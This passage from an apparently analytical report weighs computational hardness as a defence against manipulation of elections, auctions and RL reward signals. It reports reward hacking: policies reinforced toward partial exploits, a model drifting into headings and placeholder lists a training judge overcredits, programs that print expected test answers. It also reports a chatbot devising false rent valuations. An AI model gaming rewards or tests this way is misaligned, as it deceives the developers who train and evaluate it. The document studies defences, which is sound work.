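Later theorems replace the condition about two possible winners with assumptions about how people vote, and some of them concern how large a coalition must be to change the result. If n honest voters cast independent ballots, the gaps between the leading candidates' scores are typically on the order of √n. A coalition can almost always change the result if it is much larger than √n, and almost never if it is much smaller. With 10,000 honest voters, the threshold is roughly 100 manipulators.

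Under scoring rules such as Borda, the large coalition can use a simple plan in which its members all rank their shared favourite first and take turns ranking each rival last. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended the threshold to a broad class of rules that includes STV and Copeland. In Walsh's STV experiments, a coalition of about √n voters who cast identical ballots could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time. The searches were slowest for smaller coalitions, which had little chance of success.

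Other results strengthen the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which guarantees only that some election gives a voter a reason to lie. Conitzer and Walsh single out a theorem by Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz. Suppose a rule for m ≥ 3 candidates differs from every non-manipulable rule on at least a fraction ε of all possible sets of ballots. If n voters rank the candidates at random, the chance that someone can gain by lying is then at least 1 divided by some polynomial in n, m and 1/ε. Earlier work by Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan showed that, with three candidates, the chance that a randomly chosen false ballot helps also has a lower bound of this kind. A manipulator who can test ballots could therefore find a useful one by guessing repeatedly.

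These theorems show that opportunities to manipulate are not vanishingly rare, but not that they are common, since one divided by a polynomial can be a very small number. They also assume completely random rankings. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) notes that the easiness results are limited in scope and that correlated votes may behave differently. Faliszewski and Procaccia considered the question unsettled in 2010, because real votes have structure that random ones lack.

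However, that structure often helps manipulators. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line, such as from low to high taxes, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from a favourite point. Many hardness results disappear under this assumption, though difficulty does not always change steadily with the number of candidates. *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?* (Walsh, 2011), a survey, cites a rule under which each voter vetoes three candidates. With weighted votes and single-peaked preferences, manipulating this rule is easy with up to four candidates, NP-hard with five, and easy again with six or more.

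Walsh's survey concludes that computational complexity is "a rather weak and limited barrier to manipulation", but mentions that manipulation might still be hard in some cases, such as when the manipulator is uncertain about the other votes. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) also judges the barrier ineffective in many settings.

None of these experiments tested coalitions under approval-based committee rules. The evidence on human voters also comes mostly from single-winner elections. *Heuristics in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2019) cites a study of plurality elections with three options in which most participants voted strategically only when there was a clear way to benefit. Such voters may miss a profitable lie even when it is easy to compute.

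### Rewards with few components

Committee problems that are hard in the worst case also have easy cases, and many training signals fall into them. If three reward components each score every feature of a response 0 or 1, the integer program that groups interchangeable candidates needs at most nine variables to find the features with the highest minimum score. Most of the combined rewards in the mathematics and programming experiments had two or three components.

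The guarantee weakens for a long rubric because twenty components allow about a million types of feature, but the problem may still be manageable. A list of 1,000 features contains at most 1,000 types, so the program has at most 1,001 variables, and integer-programming software can often solve problems of that size. If a component needs only one suitable feature, the step-by-step method for Set Cover takes about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. This calculation assumes that a response is just a list of features with known scores. Like the other calculations about rewards in this section, it is original analysis.

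### Partial success is often enough

A nearly optimal plan is good enough for many manipulators. Under Borda, they can take turns ranking their favourite first and the other candidates in reverse order of their current scores, so that the strongest rival comes last. Conitzer and Walsh report that this greedy method needs at most one more manipulator than the smallest coalition that could succeed, even though finding an optimal plan is NP-hard.

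A coalition can also get around Yang's hardness result by dropping the members it cannot satisfy. In the AV election from Yang's proof with 1,000 points and 600 seats, each of the 1,500 manipulators approves two points. If the coalition picks 600 points at random, the probability that a given manipulator gets neither of its points is about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. About 1,260 manipulators therefore get at least one winner they approve of, and the other 240 can leave and vote honestly. The 1,260 who stay still easily outvote the four honest voters, so they can elect the 600 points, and all of them gain.

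Rewards allow the same kind of compromise. Suppose ten features would be enough to satisfy all 40 criteria in a rubric, but nobody knows which ten. A greedy search repeatedly adds the feature that satisfies the most remaining criteria. At every step, at least one of the ten unknown features satisfies a tenth or more of the remaining criteria, so the feature the search picks does too. The first feature it picks satisfies at least four criteria, the first ten together satisfy at least 29, and the first twenty satisfy all 40.

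If the reward is the share of criteria met, the response with ten features scores at least 0.725. GRPO would reinforce this response whenever the rest of its group averaged less, even though it isn't the best possible one. Gaming doesn't require the best possible response, so the difficulty of getting a perfect score doesn't prevent it.

Taking the minimum of the criteria hinders honest work as much as gaming. It removes partial credit, since a response that misses 11 criteria gets the same 0 as one that misses all 40. It also makes the best score hard to approximate. If responses are limited to ten features, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible minimum unless P = NP, because such an algorithm could tell whether the best minimum is 0 or 1, which would solve Set Cover.

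### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

A trained manipulator can learn what tends to work instead of solving each election from scratch. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to act as a single dishonest voter under eight voting methods. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

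Each network received the manipulator's own utilities and one of six kinds of information about the election:

- the number of first choices for each candidate, or only the candidates' order by first choices;
- the margin between every two candidates, the order of these margins by size, or only which candidate in each pair is ahead;
- the winner or winners if everyone votes honestly.

The network then chose from all possible rankings, of which there are 720 with six candidates. During training, it learned to pick rankings that would have been optimal in sample elections. Holliday and colleagues measured its success by the average gain in utility over an honest ballot, as a share of the utility gap between the manipulator's favourite and least favourite candidates. They drew voters' preferences from three models: independent random utilities, noisy copies of a common ranking, and positions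 on a two-dimensional map.

Sufficiently large networks benefited from manipulation under all eight methods in the first two models, even when they knew only which candidate in each pair was ahead. The gains varied widely and did not follow the worst-case results. The table compares five of the methods. Its second column refers to a lone voter who knows all the other ballots and wants to elect a particular candidate.

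| Method | Finding a successful ballot | Networks with limited information |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Highly manipulable |
| Borda | Easy | Highly manipulable, even by small networks |
| Minimax (maximin) | Easy | Among the most resistant |
| Instant runoff | NP-hard | Resistant |
| Nanson | NP-hard | Manipulable in two of the three models |

The least manipulable methods overall were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, a newer method also based on head-to-head contests. On the two-dimensional map, even the best networks could not profit under either method or under Nanson, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. Instant runoff offered larger gains to an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot, but the networks captured only part of those gains. When the networks knew only the honest winners,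 they achieved 30–40% of the ideal gain.

The elections were too small to test NP-hardness, because with six candidates a voter who knows the other ballots can try all 720 rankings. The experiment instead measured how much a manipulator can learn from incomplete information, and the networks fell further behind the ideal manipulator as the number of candidates rose from three to six. The experiment did not include coalitions or approval ballots. A policy in reward training has one advantage over these networks, because it receives a score for each response it tries and does not have to infer how other voters will behave.

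### Asking a chatbot for a strategy

Lack of expertise can also protect a system from manipulation, and language models weaken that protection. *When AI Democratizes Exploitation* (Verma and Unnikrishnan, 2025) examines Spliddit, a website that divides rent among housemates. Each person states how much every room is worth to them. The algorithm assigns rooms and rents so that nobody would prefer someone else's room at its price. Among such divisions, it chooses the one that gives the worst-off person the largest surplus, meaning the value of their room minus their rent. The site's creators had assumed that users know too little about the algorithm to manipulate it.

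Verma and Unnikrishnan asked Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the algorithm in simple terms and suggest false valuations that would let three housemates keep the three best rooms, and it supplied specific numbers. They tried this plan and three others on Spliddit's demonstration page, with five people sharing a rent of $36. They wrote the prompts themselves and did not test whether ordinary users would ask for such plans or carry them out.

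The plans changed who got which room and at what price, but did not always benefit the people who lied. The table shows their total surpluses, calculated for this report from the honest valuations in the paper.

| Plan | Who lies | Their surplus if everyone is honest | Their surplus under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep D and E out of the best rooms | A, B, C | $2.40 | −$0.60 |
| Fight back against that coalition | D, E | $1.60 | −$0.20 |
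| Lower E's rent | A, B, C, D | $3.20 | −$4.00 |
| Lower their own rent | D, E | $1.60 | −$4.00 |

The first coalition got the three best rooms, but A was no better off, and B and C paid more than their rooms were worth to them. D and E, the supposed victims, each kept the same surplus of $0.80 because their worse rooms were correspondingly cheaper. In the third plan, the helpers deliberately made a sacrifice, which raised E's surplus from $0.80 to $3.00.

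Verma and Unnikrishnan present the last plan as a success because D and E each paid $7.00, down from $9.20 and $8.20. But both moved to rooms they valued much less, while each of the three honest housemates gained $1.20. The language model made it easy to influence the algorithm, but a user who wanted to benefit would still have had to check the plan against their own valuations, which takes a few subtractions with five people and five rooms.

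## What kind of hardness could protect a training signal

A correct hardness result gives little protection if manipulators rarely meet the hard cases or can settle for less than the best plan. A training signal must also leave honest work learnable, because the same reward has to teach it. A useful barrier would therefore meet three conditions:

- gaming the reward is harder than doing the task well;
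- gaming is hard on typical tasks, not just on specially constructed ones;
- even a partial exploit is hard to find.

These conditions, and the way they apply to rewards below, are original analysis.

The hardness of manipulating egalitarian committee votes does not usefully protect a training signal. In an approval voting election, only the manipulating coalition has to solve the hard problem, because the organisers just count approvals. In training, an honest policy faces that problem as much as a dishonest one does. No proof shows that manipulation is usually hard on typical ballots, and rewards with two or three components are easy cases. Partial exploits are hard to find only when the reward is the minimum of its components, and such a reward gives no credit for honest partial progress either.

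### Auctions in which every profitable lie is hard to find

Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, came closer to meeting these conditions. They studied auctions in which people bid for bundles of goods. Finding the most valuable allocation is NP-hard, so the auctioneer uses a fast approximate method. Each winner pays for the value that the other bidders lose, as in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, but with an approximate method this payment no longer guarantees honesty. Sanghvi and Parkes proved that if the method meets two mild conditions, finding even a slightly profitable lie is NP-hard.

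A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the auctioneer accepts bids from highest to lowest and skips any that conflict with an accepted bid. A bids 5 for goods x, y and t, B bids 4 for x, and C bids 4 for y. D values x and y together at 7 and has no use for t. If D bids honestly, it wins x and y, pays 5 and gains 2. If D instead bids 9 for t alone, A's bid fails and B and C both win. The others now get 8, compared with 5 if D were absent, so D receives the difference of 3 under the payment rule.

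This lie works because D has noticed that B and C together are worth more than A, which the auctioneer's method misses. The lie raises the total value of the allocation from 7 to 8. In the auctions from the proof, a bidder who finds a profitable lie has always found a better allocation than the auctioneer did. A reward with this property would be valuable, since a policy could game it only by doing the designers' task better than they did. However, the guarantee covers only the worst case, and Sanghvi and Parkes call it substantially weaker than strategyproofness.

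### An agent that cannot find its best lie

Economists usually look for mechanisms in which honesty is the best strategy. The revelation principle justifies this by showing that a truthful mechanism can reproduce any outcome that strategic agents reach under a manipulable one. It assumes that agents find their best lies. In *The Cost and Windfall of Manipulability*, Othman and Sandholm asked whether a designer can benefit when agents fail to find them. They call a mechanism manipulation-optimal if it matches the best truthful mechanism when every agent lies optimally, and does strictly better whenever some agent does not.

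In an example that goes back to Conitzer and Sandholm, a manager asks for a team that includes friends, asks for one without friends, or states no preference. Any manager gets 1 unit of utility from a team without friends, plus 3 if the team matches a preference they hold. The human resources director gets 2 from a team with friends. The best truthful mechanism gives an indifferent manager a team without friends, for a total utility of 1. A manipulable mechanism gives that manager a team with friends instead. The manager could do better by pretending to want a team without friends, but would then have to name k people, no two of whom are friends, which means solving the Independent Set problem. If the manager fails to solve it, the total is 2.

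Such mechanisms are rare. Othman and Sandholm proved that none exists if an agent may have either of two types, meaning sets of preferences, whose best lies differ and lead to different outcomes. If an agent of one type uses the other type's lie by mistake, the agent cannot benefit, so the designer gains only if the mistake improves everything else the designer values. The opposite mistake would have to do the same, but the two outcomes cannot each be better than the other for everything else. There is also no such mechanism for a single agent if the designer cares only about that agent's utility, because mistakes cannot raise it.

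Othman and Sandholm also warn that an agent who cannot find its best manipulation will not necessarily report its true preferences. It might instead submit its best guess at a good lie, or something arbitrary. They consider their results less discouraging for voting, where the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem already rules out a reasonable truthful mechanism.

These theorems do not apply directly to ordinary reward training, where the policy has no private preferences to report, but the warning still applies. GRPO reinforces any response that scores above its group's average. If honest responses score 0.6, a partial exploit scores 0.8 and the best exploit is never sampled, training moves the policy towards the partial exploit. Similarly, Li and colleagues trained a model on the minimum of correctness and brevity, and it converged on guessing even though another policy would have received a higher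 reward.

### Borrowing hardness from cryptography

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical instances, because a code that protects only a few unusual messages is useless. Its basic tool is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse for almost every input.

Researchers have tried to build this kind of hardness into elections. *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* adds a preliminary round in which candidates face each other in pairs and the losers drop out. This makes common voting rules NP-hard to manipulate if the organisers fix the pairings before the vote. If they draw the pairings during or after the vote, manipulation falls into complexity classes that theorists believe are harder still. But organisers who choose the pairings could use them to influence the result. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for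 Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) describes a remedy by Edith Elkind and Helger Lipmaa, who compute the pairings from the votes with a one-way function.

In *Hybrid Voting Protocols and Hardness of Manipulation*, Elkind and Lipmaa report that this can make manipulation as hard as reversing the function. They leave open how to design efficient rules that are hard to manipulate on average, and note that even choosing a realistic distribution of votes is difficult.

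A one-way function makes the pairings of candidates unpredictable, but it does not make useful pairings rare, so trial and error weakens its protection. Eight candidates can be paired off in 105 ways. If each ballot produces an effectively random pairing, a manipulator who needs a particular one can expect to find it after about 105 attempts. A policy in training also works by trial and error, so an unpredictable reward would stop it only if successful exploits were extremely rare.

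### Signatures and what a reward could sign

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, used cryptography to protect a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs such as images. Attackers can often make a classifier fail by changing an input slightly. The defence uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can create but anyone can check with a matching public key:

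1. Whoever produces an input attaches a short signature to it.
2. The classifier checks the signature and rejects the input if it is invalid.
3. If the signature is valid, the classifier labels the input as usual.

An attacker who alters the image needs a new signature for it, and forging one is infeasible with limited computing power. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find a signature by exhaustive search. In the full construction, every input has its own pair of keys, and an error-correcting code protects the public key, so attackers would have to change a large part of the input to substitute their own key.

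Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a classifier resists attackers with limited computing power better than unlimited ones, and the inputs are easy to generate. Then a fast algorithm can generate satisfiability problems that almost always have solutions, but no fast algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding those solutions. This kind of protection therefore requires problems that are hard on average, and nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that such problems exist.

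This defence is hard to apply to a reward signal. The signature protects an honest party's input from someone who can change only a small part of it, but a policy writes its whole response. There is no honest author to sign the good responses in advance, and a policy that held the private key could also sign its exploits.

Developers can, however, sign evidence that comes from outside the policy. If a coding agent is rewarded for writing a program that passes tests, the system that runs the tests can sign the log, and developers can compute the reward from signed logs only. As long as the agent cannot reach the signing key, it cannot forge a passing result. But the signature only proves where the log came from. A program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers would also get a signed log, so the tests still have to measure the right thing.

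These computational barriers depend on unproven conjectures. P versus NP is still open, and digital signatures need the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two other standard hardness assumptions, but those concerned exactly how fast problems with known polynomial-time algorithms can be solved, so the NP-hardness results are unaffected.

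### Hiding the rule or the reward

Manipulators can also fail because they lack information. Elkind and Erdélyi (2012), in *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty*, considered a voter who knows only that the organisers will use one of several rules, and who wants a ballot that works under all of them. The greedy procedure of Bartholdi and colleagues still works for a lone voter and rules such as Borda, Copeland and maximin, as long as the voter checks each placement under every rule.

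Elkind and Erdélyi found two rules that are easy to manipulate separately but NP-hard to manipulate together. Each rule elects a voter's first choice if the voter ranks three special candidates last in a certain order, and otherwise elects the STV winner. The two rules require different orders, so a single ballot can use at most one of these shortcuts and must succeed under STV for the other rule. These rules are artificial, but hiding details can also protect more natural ones. A knockout tournament is easy to manipulate when voters know the schedule, and *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* reports that drawing the schedule at random can make manipulation hard.

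Uncertainty about the voting rule can protect an election even when searching for a successful ballot is easy, because there may be no ballot that succeeds under every possible rule. In that case, more computing power doesn't help a manipulator.

Rewards are harder to hide because a policy learns from its scores. Suppose a developer secretly adds 0.2 to the reward of any response that cites a source. Responses with citations then tend to score above their group's average and become more common, even though the model has no description of the bonus. The same happens with an exploit once the policy produces it by chance. If one response in a million contains the exploit, there is about a 63% chance that it appears at least once in a million responses.

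A reward component stays hidden only if it never affects training. Such a component cannot steer the policy, but developers can use it to detect when training has started to go wrong.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, which Li and colleagues adapted for their own experiments, tested a compromise in which the set of rewarded criteria keeps changing. At each training step, the method removes a random share of a rubric's criteria but keeps at least three. It scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The paper trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics that averaged almost 30 criteria.

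GPT-4o-mini judged the responses during training. Every 20 steps, the researchers also tested the model on separate questions with new rubrics, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much and did not influence training. The table shows results for the largest model. "Best" is the stronger judge's highest score, and "late" is its average score over steps 400 to 600. "Overcredited" is the share of criteria that only the training judge accepted in those steps. All figures are percentages.

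| Criteria dropped | Medical: best | Medical: late | Medical: overcredited | Science: best | Science: late | Science: overcredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropout slowed this decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the score had fallen from its peak by 16.4 points at step 600 with half the criteria dropped, and by 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower late score than dropping none.

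The medical gains may be partly chance, because nearly all the results come from single runs. The largest gain, 3.0 points, was for the 4-billion-parameter model, whose late score rose from 23.2 to 26.2 when half the criteria were dropped. A second run with the same dropout rate scored 23.1, showing no gain. The largest model's 7.0-point improvement on science questions is harder to attribute to chance.

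Dropout does not change a response's average reward. If a trick satisfies one of 30 equally weighted criteria, it normally adds 1/30 to the reward. With half the criteria dropped, it adds 1/15 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the average is the same. But dropout makes the reward noisier, especially for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. *Rubric Dropout* suggests that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, but treats the explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

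This may also be why the method failed in Li and colleagues' experiments, which had only two auxiliary rewards. In a group with no correct response, a shortcut gains an advantage whenever its reward is active and loses nothing when that reward is absent. Dropout therefore reduces how often the shortcut is rewarded but never discourages it in such groups.

Criteria that repeat one another also weaken the protection. One medical rubric has three criteria about the same fact, that an elbow injury becomes rare in children over five. If each criterion is dropped independently half the time, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. A variant called block dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the whole group is absent half the time. In the reported comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8 comes from the second pair of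 runs on the 4-billion-parameter medical model. In the first pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

In these experiments, the held-out judge offered more protection than dropout. Stopping training of the largest model at the judge's highest score would have given 31.2 on medical questions and 67.5 on science questions without dropping any criteria, compared with best late scores of 30.1 and 57.4 with dropout. Picking the highest of 30 noisy measurements exaggerates the benefit somewhat, but is very unlikely to account for the 10-point gap on science questions. The protection would weaken if developers used the same judge to choose among many training runs, because they would also be selecting for responses that the judge overrates.
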